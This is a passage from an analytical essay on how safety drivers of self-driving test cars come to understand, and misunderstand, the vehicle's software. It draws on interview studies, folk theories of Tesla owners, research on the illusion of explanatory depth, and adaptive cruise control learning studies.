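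P7's case is the most dangerous for a driver. P22 and P14 knew that the engineers were unsure, and both said they responded by paying close attention. P7, however, had a definite statement from someone who knew more than he did. An engineer can honestly say he has fixed a fault after finding a mistake in the program, correcting it and seeing the car pass a check. But he may have corrected a different mistake from the one that caused the trouble, or corrected the right one only for some scenes. When he says "fixed", he means that he expects the fault to be gone, but the driver may take him to mean that it is gone.

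The way companies organise development can add to the ignorance. Drivers told Chu and colleagues that developers further up the chain did not have to take part in road tests. Chu and colleagues argue that these developers could not predict precisely how their work would perform in real traffic, and that their distance from the road tests might make them feel less responsible for it. When a part fails, the engineer in the car may not have written it, and its developer may never have seen it operate on a busy street.

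Many car companies have also adopted "agile" development, in which small teams build and release software in short cycles and change their plans as they go. Pir Muhammad and colleagues describe how it moves decisions from managers who plan the whole system to the teams themselves. This is a sensible way to build something whose requirements keep changing, but it also means that an engineer from the planning team may know little about what the perception team changed last week. When a driver asks him why the car has started hesitating around cyclists, he might explain the planner well even though the cause is in another part of the system.

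Chu and colleagues have only the drivers' accounts, which may make the engineers sound more ignorant than they were. An engineer who said "We don't know yet" may have found the answer a few days later, and drivers who had finished their shift might never have heard it. An engineer may also have known roughly what was wrong and preferred not to discuss it. Even so, P7 described a near collision, and a specific event is harder to attribute to a misunderstanding than an impression is.

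### Hand-written rules and learned models

How much an engineer can explain also depends on how the developers built the software. Suppose a programmer wrote the braking threshold as a rule that the car brakes when the software detects an object in its path with at least 60% confidence. An engineer who changes 60 to 80 knows this will affect only decisions where the confidence is between 60% and 80%. He can run last month's recordings through the new version and list each time the car would no longer brake. Perhaps 40 of those objects were bags and three were boxes. He can tell the driver this accurately in one sentence.

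A hand-written planner can contain thousands of rules, and changing one may affect when another applies. Even engineers who wrote every line can be surprised by how the rules interact. But they can follow the program step by step afterwards and find the rule that made the car brake, or the one that stopped it from braking.

A learned driving model contains no such line because it is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, or "weights", that turns sensor data into a planned path or steering and braking commands. End-to-end systems are the fullest example of such a model.

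Developers often train such a model to imitate people, using recordings of human driving. For each moment in a recording, the network outputs an action, and the training program measures how far this is from what the human driver did. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After a huge number of these adjustments, the network drives more or less like the people in the recordings. No one has written a rule for when it should brake for a box. Whether it brakes depends on a great many weights, which also affect how it follows a lorry or passes a cyclist.

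This makes it harder to say what a new version will do. If the car brakes late for boxes, the developers can add more recordings that include boxes and train the network again, but the training may also change how the car behaves at a junction where there has never been a box. "Better at handling debris" would then be a true but incomplete description of the new version, and the engineer would have to test the car to find out what else had changed. A company that worked this way would struggle to resolve P22's complaint about rough descriptions of new versions, however willing its engineers were to talk.

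A network can also do the right thing for a reason nobody intended. Suppose that in most of the recordings where someone brakes for a box, the car in front has braked as well. The network might learn to respond to the brake lights and hardly at all to the box. It would do well in training and in most traffic. An engineer who had watched it stop for fifty boxes would reasonably tell the driver that it can handle them. But it would fail to stop for a box on an empty road, where there are no brake lights ahead.

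Many cars fall between the two designs. If a company uses learned networks for perception and hand-written rules for planning, the engineer can at least check whether the software detected the box. Some end-to-end models also produce a list of detected objects for people to look at. The list is useful, but the box may appear on it and still have little effect on the path the network produces.

Chu and colleagues don't describe how the software in their drivers' cars worked, so we can't tell whether P14's engineers were struggling with a learned model or with ordinary programming errors.

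Engineers have several methods for finding out why a network made a decision. One produces a heat map, which marks the parts of the camera image that most influenced the decision. If the map is bright over the brake lights and dark over the box, the engineer has good reason to suspect the problem described above. If it is bright over the box, he knows only that the box mattered, not whether the network treated it as an obstacle or as a shadow.

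The engineer can also remove the car in front from the recording, using editing software or a simulator, and see whether the network still brakes. This gives much better evidence about causes because only one thing has changed. But the result applies only to that scene, and he has to repeat the test with other boxes, roads and weather before he can tell the driver anything general. He also has to suspect that the brake lights matter before he would think to run the test.

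A third approach is to generate explanations in ordinary language, such as "slowing down for a pedestrian." Chu and colleagues recommend making these systems easier for users to interpret, and they cite a 2022 method for generating causal explanations of a vehicle's planned movements. A sentence is much easier for a driver to use than a heat map. With a learned model, however, the sentence may come from a part of the network that has learned to produce plausible descriptions of driving. It can match what the car did without giving the actual reason, and neither the driver nor the engineer can tell from the wording.

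All three methods work best when an engineer has a recording of the event and plenty of time to study it. They can help the engineer give a better explanation the next morning, but they are much less useful for listing the scenes in which the car will fail, which is the information a driver would most like to have.

A developer of learned models could answer that none of this matters much to a driver. People can't fully explain their own driving either, but a passenger who knows someone well can still predict when he will brake. A model trained on human driving may feel more natural to an experienced driver than a planner full of cautious rules. P11 described with pleasure a car that sped up and slowed down just when P11 wanted it to. If learned models make cars like that more common, drivers might get better at predicting what the car will do even though they understand less about how it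 works.

This may be true of ordinary traffic, but a safety driver is there for the moments when the car stops driving as a person would. A model that has learned to brake when it sees brake lights ahead looks human until it has to brake without them. The driver gets less warning of such a failure when the model imitates people well the rest of the time.

### What better teaching could change

Teaching could largely fix explanations that cover only what is being tested. An engineer can tell the driver what else a change affects and ask the driver to predict what the car will do. Nothing about the technology prevents this, but it takes some of the engineer's time, which the company would have to set aside.

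Experts' misjudgement of beginners is harder to correct, since warnings and incentives don't seem to help. Teaching can still work around it. An engineer who has just heard a driver's prediction no longer has to guess what the driver knows. A company could also have an experienced driver explain what to do in a particular scene and an engineer explain the principle behind it. This would use the strengths that Hinds and colleagues found in each kind of teacher.

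Better lessons alone won't make drivers speak up. P11 was afraid of what the leader would think, and an excellent course wouldn't have removed that fear. Changes to the workplace would probably help more, such as giving drivers someone to ask who has no say over their jobs, or having engineers talk openly about their own wrong guesses. We can't judge from the interviews how well these changes would work.

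If the engineers can't explain why a new version behaves strangely, more classes won't help the driver understand it, and learned models are likely to increase the amount of behaviour that engineers can't explain. Engineers can still teach drivers the limits of what they know. An engineer could tell the driver that the new version yields to cyclists differently, that the team has tried it only in daylight, and that a fault marked as fixed has passed one test on a closed track. P7 would have approached that obstacle differently if the engineer had told him how little the team had tested the fix.

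## How incomplete knowledge turns into wrong beliefs about the car

A driver who has heard only part of an explanation still has to judge whether the car will stop for a box. He guesses the rest from what he can see and what colleagues have told him, and he may feel as certain of his guesses as he does of the explanation.

Chu and colleagues write that their drivers reported usually having misunderstandings about the system, because they had no clear idea of how it worked. People rarely know which of their current beliefs are wrong, so the drivers were presumably describing misunderstandings they had already discovered, and nobody counted the ones they hadn't.

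### Missing, outdated, false and too general

A driver's knowledge of the car can be missing, out of date, false, or true but too general to predict what the car will do.

Suppose the traffic lights at a junction have failed and a police officer is directing the cars by hand. The safety driver has never seen the car in this situation, and no one has told him whether the software can follow hand signals. If he realizes that he doesn't know what the car will do, he will probably take over well before the junction, and his ignorance will do no harm.

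Outdated knowledge is harder to notice. Over several months, a driver learns that the car waits for a six-second gap before turning across oncoming traffic. Then the company installs a new software version that accepts a four-second gap. The car pulls out in front of a van with enough time to clear the junction, but the driver thinks it has made a mistake and brakes, stopping the car in the van's path.

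Suppose a car slows down at pedestrian crossings because its software takes their positions from a map, but the safety driver thinks its cameras recognise the stripes. He has correctly predicted that the car would slow down at hundreds of crossings, since nearly all of them have stripes and are also on the map. But when he expects it to slow down at a crossing the council painted last week, it doesn't, because that crossing isn't on the map yet.

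P12's company warned that the radar often misses low objects. The warning may be true, but it is too general for the driver to know whether it covers a kerbstone, a cardboard box or a dog lying in the road. He also doesn't know whether the lidar would detect what the radar missed. If he braked for everything below knee height, he would never finish a test, so he has to decide case by case, much as he would have without the warning.

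Only the driver at the broken traffic lights has much chance of noticing his problem in time. A driver whose belief was true last week feels just as sure of it after the update has made it false, and the driver with the theory about stripes has seen it seemingly confirmed hundreds of times. Filling a gap in knowledge with a wrong belief is therefore often more dangerous than leaving it open, because the driver stops being careful about it.

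Some of the Chinese drivers had filled gaps in their knowledge before they sat in the car. Chu and colleagues found that newcomers took their ideas from news and social media, which often contained errors. P26 had believed the publicity about self-driving cars and found during training that the real ones were not like those on television. P10 was at first too scared to get in. A few days in the car corrected both beliefs, which were about whether the car could drive at all. Experience in the car is much less likely to correct beliefs about why it brakes at one junction and not at the next.

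### Blaming the parts they can see

When the researchers asked drivers what they understood about the technology, most talked about hardware. P19 knew little about algorithms but could describe the lidar, radar and cameras, their range and settings, and how to do simple debugging on them. P16 had trouble with "those red and green codes", presumably the coloured text on an engineer's screen, and was more comfortable with the hardware. The drivers also judged how capable a car was by its hardware. When something went wrong, they suspected the hardware before the algorithm. P15 said that if the car suddenly stalled, the first step was to check the radar, camera and other sensors.

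This is partly sensible. A driver can see a cracked camera and wipe a dirty one, and at some companies looking after the hardware is part of the job, but he can't do anything about the planning software at the roadside. Any technician would start with a quick check that might solve the problem. P15 was also describing what to check, not deciding what was wrong. It becomes a problem if the driver finds nothing wrong with the sensors and keeps blaming them.

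Suppose the same car stops suddenly on three different days, for three different reasons, with the same hardware-minded driver at the wheel.

On Monday a lorry throws mud over the lidar's window. The lidar returns too few measurements, a software self-check detects this, and the car stops. The driver gets out, finds the mud, wipes it off and drives on. He correctly concludes that a dirty sensor stopped the car, and he now knows to expect trouble behind lorries in wet weather.

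On Wednesday steam is rising from a manhole. The lidar is clean and working properly, since laser pulses bounce off steam. The perception software then makes a false detection: it groups the measurements into a solid object and labels it a vehicle, and the car stops. The driver finds no dirt on the lidar but wipes it anyway. By the time he is back in his seat, the steam has drifted away and the car moves off. He may conclude that the dirt was too fine to see, or that the lidar is oversensitive. The second guess is closer to the truth, but a better lidar would only have measured the steam more precisely. On the next cold morning he expects no trouble because the sensors are spotless, but the car stops suddenly at every steaming manhole.

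Suppose a woman is standing at a crossing, looking at her phone. The sensors detect her, the perception software labels her a pedestrian, and the prediction software correctly predicts that she will stay where she is. The car stops anyway, because the planner has a rule to stop whenever a pedestrian is within a metre of the kerb at a crossing. The safety driver can see that she isn't going anywhere, so he concludes that the camera system wrongly detected her as walking. He may then be more alert at dusk, when he thinks cameras work badly, and relax at noon. But the car will also stop for people waiting at crossings at noon, when a van following closely could run into it.

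The driver felt the same braking each time and looked at the same sensors. He got clear evidence about the cause only on Monday, when he saw mud on a cloth, and it supported the theory he already had. Nothing he saw at the other two stops obviously contradicted that theory. If he reports all three as sensor trouble, he may also send the developers to look in the wrong place.

We don't know how often real drivers make the mistakes of Wednesday and Friday. If most sudden stops at P15's company did come from dirty or broken sensors, suspecting the sensors first would be a good habit. To find out, someone would have to compare the drivers' explanations with the company's fault records, which Chu and colleagues did not have. They cite other research for the risk of misattribution (blaming a fault on the wrong cause), but don't describe any of their drivers doing it.

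### What Tesla owners believe about their cars

People who have never worked for a car company explain their cars' mistakes in similar ways. Researchers call these explanations "folk theories", which users build from experience and hearsay to make sense of a system they can't look into. For *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 American drivers who had owned a car with advanced driver assistance for at least six months, and asked how they explained its unexpected behaviour. Twelve drove Teslas, ten of them with a beta version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), which despite its name is a Level 2 system and needs constant supervision.

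Many of their theories were about what the car could see. One driver thought that on crowded streets the car sensed so many things at once that it stopped and would not move. A Polestar driver thought the system didn't get enough input to keep going on long empty roads in Montana and North Dakota. Another said his car tried to stop at the top of a hill because it couldn't see the road on the other side.

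Two drivers had theories about why the car might not avoid a box in the road. One had watched his Tesla swerve round a deer but said it would drive straight through large boxes and potholes, which he attributed to size. The other said the car would not avoid anything that didn't look like a cone. Perry and Ammari interpret both theories as the idea that the car has a library of objects it recognises and cannot detect anything else.

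Drivers tried and failed to explain some of the car's behaviour. Several described "phantom braking", in which the car slows sharply for no apparent reason. One suspected the shadows of overpasses caused it. Another wondered whether an optical illusion in the front camera made the road look like a hole, but admitted he hadn't worked it out.

Unlike the drivers who blamed the car's perception, one driver thought his Tesla hesitated at left turns because the developers had made its algorithms too cautious. This explanation is about planning, much like the correct one for Friday's stop, and he reached it without an engineer's help. Drivers can evidently think of causes they can't see, at least when the car hesitates in front of something it has plainly detected.

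Perry and Ammari warn that many of these theories are technically inaccurate and could lead drivers to trust the car in the wrong places. But they had little way to check any particular theory, because only one participant gave them her car's data logs. The driver who thought overload had stopped his car may have been wrong, but we can't tell from the interview.

In the other recent study, *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026) interviewed 17 FSD users between March and July 2024 about what makes them vulnerable when they supervise the car. They don't analyse folk theories, but they do report where owners get their information. Their table of participants lists YouTube as a source for ten of the 17. One woman learned mainly by watching her husband, who had used the system for longer.

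Knowledge of the car can also become outdated. One participant, a software engineer, said that after each software update you had to start building trust again by finding out what the system could and couldn't do. Someone can know how software is written in general without knowing what has changed in a particular car.

The two papers don't appear to share a sample. They have different authors, and neither team mentions the other's interviews. Perry and Ammari included four drivers of other makes, while Mukherjee and colleagues interviewed only FSD users, one of them in Canada. But both teams recruited on Reddit, Facebook and X, so an enthusiastic owner could have taken part in both. It is safer to treat the papers as studies of much the same community than as independent evidence.

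The two studies disagree about how isolated owners are. Perry and Ammari write that none of their participants knew whether other drivers had had the same failures, but several of Mukherjee and colleagues' participants had heard about phantom braking or difficult junctions from other users before experiencing them. Contact with other users can spread errors, because an owner who watches videos can add a stranger's mistaken theory to his own mistakes and then see his car appear to confirm it.

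None of these owners had an engineer in the next seat, but they differ from safety drivers in too many other ways for similar misconceptions in the two groups to show that the engineers make no difference. The owners chose to buy or subscribe to the system and could turn it off wherever they distrusted it, whereas safety drivers have to go where the test plan sends them. Most of the Chinese drivers had no degree, while Mukherjee and colleagues' participants included two doctors and several people who worked in software. The interview questions differed too. Perry and Ammari asked specifically about behaviour that contradicted expectations, which encourages people to offer theories, while Chu and colleagues asked more broadly about how drivers perceived the car.

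The owners formed theories like these without any help from an engineer, so a brief or careless explanation isn't needed to start one. To find out whether engineers make the theories better, researchers could compare drivers who ride with engineers to drivers who don't, all at one company and with the same car and software version. They could show each driver recordings that stop just before the car acts, and ask what it will do next and why. No one did this in the three studies.

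### Feeling that you understand

The owner who couldn't explain phantom braking at least knew he didn't understand it. A driver who wrongly thinks he understands the car's behavior has less reason to ask an engineer about it.

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described a common form of this mistake, the "illusion of explanatory depth": people think they can explain how things work in much more detail than they can. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later paper on individual differences in the illusion, describes the experiments. The researchers taught participants to rate their understanding on a seven-point scale, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Participants then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener, and wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of them. Next they answered a question that required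 them to understand the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

People rated their understanding lower once they had tried to explain how things worked. Someone might give himself a five for zips, begin writing, and discover that he doesn't know how the slider locks the teeth together. Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimated their understanding of mechanisms much more than their knowledge of facts, stories or procedures, such as how to cook pasta. The illusion was strongest for things with visible parts. Later researchers have found it in experts as well as novices.

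Meyers and colleagues (2023) report in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* that explaining an unrelated phenomenon can also expose the illusion. People's first ratings may therefore reflect a general feeling of competence as well as what they think they know about zips.

A fall in someone's rating could simply mean that he has become more modest. Lawson (2006), in *The science of cycology*, tested knowledge directly by asking people about the basic design of a bicycle. They often made serious mistakes, such as believing that the chain goes round the front wheel as well as the back one. Bicycle experts and people who had a real bicycle in front of them during the test made fewer mistakes, but still made some. People made these mistakes even though almost all of a bicycle is visible. Most of what matters in a lidar is inside the box, so a driver who looks at one every morning may know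 less about it than he thinks.

P21 is not a clear case of the illusion, because he felt able to do what the engineers did, and the illusion concerns what people can explain. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, write that adults judge their knowledge of procedures much more accurately than their knowledge of explanations. If P21 had learned to query the database, change a setting and replace a sensor, he was probably right that he could do those things. He was also one of three drivers who told Chu and colleagues that they wanted to become hardware engineers, so he may not have been thinking of the planning software.

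The driver could still have mistaken knowing how to operate the car for knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* discusses how easily people confuse these two kinds of knowledge about a device. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to pair it with a phone, not how short-range radio works. Similarly, a driver who can change the braking threshold may feel that he knows how the car determines when to brake.

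Learning from engineers, who are very credible sources, could add to this feeling. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that the illusion may grow when people mistake a source's shallow explanation for a deep one. The Tesla owners' videos may have a similar effect, since *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* describes how learners assume that understanding what they observe means they also understand the underlying mechanism.

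The experiment would be easy to run on P21. He would rate how well he understood why the car brakes for a box, write out each step from the laser pulse to the brakes, and then rate his understanding again. No one has done this, so we can't say that he had the illusion. Several other drivers apparently didn't. P15 described the drivers' understanding as superficial, and P19 claimed only "some basic hardware concepts". P19 listed mostly facts, such as the range of the sensors, and people judge their knowledge of facts fairly well.

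The work of the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans suggests a more generous view of P21. They argue that a person can acquire real expertise, which they call "interactional expertise", through long conversation with specialists, without being able to do the specialists' work. Someone who has it can discuss the subject fluently, follow an argument between two specialists and notice when one of them is talking nonsense. A safety driver with this expertise could ask the engineer whether the planner or the perception software had changed, and understand why it mattered.

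This view supports P17's efforts to spend more time with engineers. It fits P21 less well, because he claimed he could do the work, whereas Collins and Evans's idea suggests only that he could talk about it. Learning to talk about it this way also takes a lot of conversation, in which the specialists correct the newcomer's mistakes. The short explanations that P15 described could teach a driver the vocabulary and little else. He might then say "false detection" in the right places, and both he and the engineer would take this as a sign that he understood.

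### When a wrong theory is good enough

A driver's theory about the car can be useful even if it's wrong. The owner who believed that his Tesla avoided only things that looked like cones was probably wrong about the software, but his theory gave him a good reason to take over when he saw a box. Perry and Ammari make a similar point about the drivers they studied, who used inaccurate theories to decide where they could trust the car. One driver avoided using the system in places full of tourists.

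Keil, who helped discover the illusion, thinks shallow understanding can still be useful. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (2010), he describes ordinary people's explanations as coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent, but adds that scientists may not be so different, and science works anyway. In an earlier paper, *Folkscience* (2003), he argues that people have rough frameworks of expectations, which limit the explanations they make up on the spot, and some ability to judge and rely on what other people know. On this view, a safety driver needs a rough idea of which scenes cause trouble and an engineer to ask about the rest, rather than an accurate theory of the planner.

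An explanation may help a driver even if he half forgets it. Chuey, Lockhart and Keil accept that people are bad at learning and remembering mechanisms, but argue that exposure to them still refines their intuitions. A driver may forget what the engineer said about confidence thresholds and still remember that the car can detect something and not brake for it.

This defence of rough knowledge works well for most purposes, but less well in a moving car, because the driver can't consult anyone in the second before a takeover. He has to rely on his own theory of how the car works, and it has to be good enough even in situations he hasn't met before.

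Suppose a driver believes the car stops on crowded streets because it has too much to process, when the real cause is Friday's rule about pedestrians near the kerb. A busy shopping street nearly always has someone standing at a crossing, so he expects sudden stops there and gets them. If the car stops suddenly 100 times in a month, 95 times on busy streets and five times on quiet ones where a single person is waiting to cross, he is ready for the 95. He is unprepared for the other five because he thinks he can relax on quiet streets.

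Because of this theory, he also expects trouble where there is none. On a motorway full of cars but with no pedestrians, he keeps his foot over the brake and may take over unnecessarily. This is usually the less dangerous mistake, and a company might prefer its drivers to make it. But braking manually in fast, dense traffic still carries some risk, and it prevents the developers from recording what the car would have done.

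A false theory still predicts what the car does as long as the cue the driver watches for occurs with the real cause. Where there are crowds, there are usually people at the kerb, and stripes on the road usually mark crossings that are on the map. An owner with an ordinary commute may never leave the streets where this holds, but a safety driver can expect to leave them regularly, because a company that tests its car properly will send it to new places.

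One participant in Mukherjee and colleagues' study had driven through certain junctions about a hundred times. He said the car did the same thing 98 times and then suddenly did something else. A theory that explains only the car's usual behavior could be enough for a passenger, but not for a safety driver, who is employed to handle the exceptions.

A new software version can remove the real cause while the driver's clue remains, even on the same route. If the developers remove the rule about pedestrians at the kerb, the sudden stops on the shopping street will end. The driver who blamed them on an overloaded computer will probably conclude that the car now has a faster one.

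## Whether time at the wheel corrects wrong beliefs

Safety drivers watch the car for hours every day, so they have far more chances than most people to discover that they were wrong about it. Chu and colleagues conclude that the drivers they studied came to understand the car more accurately over time. The paper describes this as calibration, which means bringing a mental model, and the trust based on it, into line with what the car can do.

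### The three stages

Chu and colleagues divide calibration into a preparatory, an initial and a regular stage. In the preparatory stage, the future driver knows the car only secondhand and is more likely to fear the technology or admire it too much. In the initial stage, the company trains him and puts him in the car, and his ideas change fast, as P10's and P26's did. In the regular stage, which covers the rest of the job, he learns more from his own practice than from the company, and his mental model moves closer to what the car can actually do.

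The evidence for this convergence is thin. Chu and colleagues quote P1, who took about a year to get to know the car and felt more able to predict it. An interview can't show whether P1's predictions had improved. To find out, someone would have had to record P1's predictions in the first month and again a year later, and compare both sets with what the car did.

A driver's mental model of the car can improve overall while some errors remain, so the misunderstandings that drivers reported don't rule out convergence. A driver might go from predicting the car correctly in 80 scenes out of 100 to 95, and rightly feel that he knows it much better, but he would still be wrong about the other five and wouldn't know which they were.

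P1's claim is most plausible for things the car does all day, such as how much room it leaves beside a parked lorry, because the driver can make a prediction, see the result a few seconds later, and soon try again. It is less plausible for beliefs about why the car behaves as it does. Drivers said they didn't know the "standard answer" and could only check their ideas against what the car did. A driver who thinks the car recognises the stripes of a crossing could see it behave as expected hundreds of times, even if that belief is wrong.

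### Learning from a fright

Many of the drivers said the theory from their training did little to calibrate their mental models. They preferred trial and error because they found it better for exploring the car's limits and its lessons easier to remember. P12, for instance, found the company's warning about low objects useful only after being frightened by a sudden obstacle.

It makes sense that P12 learned more from the fright than from the warning. The warning was a general fact about radar. In the fright, P12 saw how that fact applied to a particular object at a particular distance, and how little time there was to brake. People also tend to remember frightening events well.

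But P12 had already been warned that radar misses low objects, and may have needed both the warning and the near miss to learn the right lesson. Although the warning didn't help in the moment, a driver who had never heard it might have blamed the near miss on low sun or a dirty camera.

Ordinary car owners also learn by trying features out, but about as many learn from the manual, which tells them which failures to look for. In *Driver perceptions of advanced driver assistance systems and safety*, Le Page, Millar and colleagues surveyed 1,018 American vehicle owners in June 2020 and asked what had contributed to their knowledge of the driver assistance in their cars. Respondents could choose several answers. Trying the features out was chosen by 37.9%, reading the manual by 37.4%, and a driving course by only 7.7%.

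Chu and colleagues call trial and error "a costly way to learn", because the driver risks crashes and traffic violations while gaining experience. US injury records give some idea of the physical harm. TechCrunch obtained data from the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration on people testing cars for Waymo and for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. According to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, the data include at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025, among them whiplash and sprains.

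BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* reports that eleven of the injuries in 2025 were at Transdev, which employs testers for Waymo in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. One driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after the car braked for no known reason. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* reports that the cars often braked for debris that wasn't there, and that Zoox contractors said the software would shut down and stop the car abruptly.

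These figures probably leave out some injuries, since OSHA requires employers to report only certain cases. We also can't tell from them how risky the job is, because the accounts leave out how many people did the testing and for how many hours. And the injuries come from riding in an unfinished car, whatever the driver believes about it. A driver who understood the software perfectly would still have trouble bracing for debris that only the software detects. The driver in Phoenix suffered a lot and learned very little, because nobody could explain the braking or say when to expect it again.

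### Drivers who start with a wrong description

Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, describes two studies of how people's mental models of adaptive cruise control change as they learn to use it. The system is much simpler than a self-driving car. It keeps a car at a set speed and slows it down to keep its distance from the vehicle in front. Its sensors can't handle every situation, so the driver sometimes has to step in.

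The first study took place in a driving simulator. Beggiato divided 51 people into three matched groups of 17 and gave each group a different description of the same system. One description was correct. Another was idealised and left out problems the drivers would meet. The third warned of problems that never occurred. Everyone then drove the same 56 km of motorway three times within six weeks and filled in questionnaires about how they thought the system worked.

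With experience, the mental models of the two misinformed groups moved towards that of the correctly informed group. This supports the idea of convergence and, unlike P1's statement, is based on repeated measurement. However, the conditions of the experiment favoured learning. The system never changed and the drivers kept returning to the same stretch of motorway, so they could recognise a problem they had met on an earlier drive.

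Beggiato also tested whether drivers were alert at the right moments. The drivers had a visual side task, on the assumption that they would pause it when they expected trouble. Correctly informed drivers paused it before difficult situations developed, but those given the idealised description began to do so only after a problem had surprised them once.

This is evidence against P12's low opinion of warnings, because the correctly informed drivers used their warnings without having to be frightened first. But drivers on a simulated motorway have time to see a situation coming, and P12 was talking about obstacles that appear suddenly. The description in the experiment may also have been easier to apply than a remark that radar often misses low objects.

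Trust changed differently from accuracy. It grew steadily among the correctly informed drivers, although they met the same failures as the others. It also grew, from a lower start, among those who had heard about imaginary problems. In the group given the idealised description, it kept falling and did not recover. Beggiato concludes that trial and error without accompanying information isn't enough to build stable trust and acceptance. A car owner who loses trust could switch the system off for good. A safety driver can't do that, and some distrust is part of the job, but a driver who feels misled may take over more often than necessary.

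In the second study in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, 15 people who had never used adaptive cruise control read the owner's manual, then drove a real car over the same route ten times in two months. Their learning followed the power law of learning, in which each doubling of practice brings the same proportional improvement. For example, a learner who made 100 errors on the first drive and 70 on the second would make about 49 on the fourth and 34 on the eighth, so most of the progress comes early. Learning, trust and acceptance levelled off after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours at the wheel.

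In both studies, drivers tended to forget limitations they did not encounter. This was partly good in the simulator, where one group expected problems that did not exist. On the road, however, the forgotten limitations were real ones that drivers had read about in the manual. Drivers can't learn from uneventful driving whether a warning is false or is true but concerns something rare. In the simulator, drivers who had stopped expecting a problem were already less alert to it on the second drive.

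If P12 had never encountered a low obstacle, months of uneventful driving might have weakened P12's belief in the company's warning. Experience would then have made P12's mental model less accurate while P12 grew more comfortable in the car.

Forgetting a warning can also affect what a driver does in an emergency. Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, studied 26 people, some of whom already used the system. They found that the users' mental models influenced how they reacted when the system failed, but their trust in it did not. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of trust, so the result about mental models is more useful.

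### Waiting for a rare fault

Beggiato's drivers could learn about a failure within three drives because it occurred on their route. A car good enough for public roads handles most scenes correctly, so a safety driver may wait a long time to see it make a particular mistake.

As an invented example, suppose that the car fails to brake in one out of every 500 encounters with small objects in the road, and that a driver has 20 such encounters per shift. If the failures occur at random, the chance of seeing none in n encounters is 0.998ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the driver needs about 1,500 encounters, or 75 shifts. At five shifts a week, that takes 15 weeks.

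If the company changes the software every ten shifts, the driver has only 200 encounters with each version, which gives him about a 33% chance of seeing the fault before the next version arrives. Seeing it once may not teach him much, because almost anything about the object, the street or the conditions that afternoon could have caused a single failure. He has about a 6% chance of seeing it at least twice in the same version, which would let him compare the failures.

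The other two-thirds of the time, the driver sees the car handle 200 small objects without a mistake. A car that failed an average of once in 67 encounters would also do this about 5% of the time, so by the usual statistical standard, he can't rule out a fault more than seven times as common as the real one. He would still naturally take the 200 successes as proof that the car is reliable.

Real faults don't occur purely at random. P15 described a problem that came back whenever the car approached a certain intersection, and any driver on that route would know about it within a day or two. Other faults may occur only in conditions that the driver's route doesn't include, such as a crossing that isn't on the map yet, and the driver won't see those however many shifts they work. The calculation suits faults between these extremes, whose cause is present only now and then and isn't visible to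 the driver.

Drivers can learn of a rare fault sooner by sharing what they see. If ten of them drive the same version for ten shifts, they have 2,000 encounters in total, and the chance that at least one driver meets the fault is about 98%. Conversations with colleagues like those P11 had could therefore teach a driver more about rare faults than months of his own driving. But the driver who saw the fault has to mention it to the others, and P23, who waited to be certain before sharing a guess, might not have.

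### A car that keeps changing

Chu and colleagues write that drivers had to form new mental models every time the algorithms, the system or the hardware changed. This probably overstates the problem, because a new version usually leaves much of the car's behaviour as it was. But drivers get only a rough idea from the engineers' briefings of which parts have changed.

A safety driver may keep a belief that is no longer true, as the driver who braked in front of the van did, or drop one that still is. For example, if he hears that the new version is better with debris, he may stop covering the brake for boxes, although the developers improved only how it handles plastic bags. P22 responded by concentrating hard, which is sensible but means being as vigilant as a beginner at the start of every version.

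Beggiato's results suggest that a driver could learn the common behaviour of a new version quite quickly. If people need only a few hours to learn adaptive cruise control, an experienced safety driver might get used to a different following distance or a slower turn within a few shifts. It could easily take longer, because a self-driving car does many more things than cruise control. But the driver at least has a chance of learning common behaviour before the next version arrives, and usually has no such chance with a fault that occurs once in 500 encounters.

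P1's year of getting to know the car probably spanned several software versions, so most of what P1 had learned by the end must have been knowledge that stays true after an update, such as how cautious the car generally is or how far its sensors reach. This may be another reason why drivers prefer to learn about hardware, since a new software version doesn't change the range of the lidar.

Changing employers can have an even larger effect than an update. The cars at P9's first company often braked abruptly, while those at the second were much smoother. If P9 had kept the old expectations, P9 would have worried needlessly about sudden stops, a fairly harmless mistake. A driver who moved in the opposite direction and kept the old expectations would trust a rough car as if it were smooth. When drivers change companies, not all of their years of experience apply to the car they drive now.

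### What a takeover hides

A driver who takes over also loses the chance to see what the car would have done. When he brakes for the box and the car stops, he may feel that he has just prevented a crash, but the software might have been about to brake as well.

How often this happens depends partly on the company. P23's company wanted its drivers to hold back from taking over. P19's leader insisted on prompt takeovers, so the drivers there rarely tested the car's limits.

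In the earlier example of a box on the road, a driver who plans to brake firmly has to decide before a working car would have begun to slow down, so he doesn't learn whether it would have. A driver who is willing to make an emergency stop has a little less than half a second to notice whether the car has begun to brake. Over hundreds of boxes, even that could teach him a lot.

Early takeovers also make rare faults even harder to see. If the driver in the invented example takes over in half of his 200 encounters before he can see what the car would do, he can learn from only the other 100, and his chance of seeing the fault within one version drops from 33% to about 18%.

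Time at the wheel corrects some wrong beliefs more than others. A driver who wrongly thinks that the car can't handle boxes takes over at every box, so he never sees it stop for one and has no reason to change his mind. If he wrongly thinks that it can handle them, he leaves the car alone and finds out when it fails. Under a policy like that of P19's leader, drivers should therefore tend to stay too cautious about the scenes they distrust. This is the safer mistake, and the policy may well be right for a car that is still unreliable. But it means that a driver's long experience can consist largely of taking over before he sees what the car would do.

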